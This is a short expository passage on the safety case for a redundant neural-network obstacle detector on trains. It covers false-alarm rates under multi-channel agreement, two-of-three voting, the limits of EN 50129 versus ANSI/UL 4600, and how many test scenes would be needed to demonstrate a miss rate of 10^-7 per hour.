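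Requiring six channels to agree that the track is clear also multiplies false alarms. If each channel independently reported an obstacle on 1% of clear-track images, the train would receive a stop signal on almost 6% of them. Peleska and colleagues suggest accepting agreement between two of the three modules once the channels improve, which would reduce needless stops. But the system would then miss an obstacle if two modules failed, rather than all three.

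The railway standard EN 50129 allows redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, so a safety case under it cannot rely on combining imperfectly trained networks. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore use ANSI/UL 4600 for this part of the safety case. Testing the complete detector directly would avoid the independence assumption. At two obstacle events a day, the limit of 10^-7 per hour allows the detector to miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 2.5 million independent obstacle scenes without a miss. When Peleska and colleagues published their report in 2023, no public collection of railway obstacle images existed.
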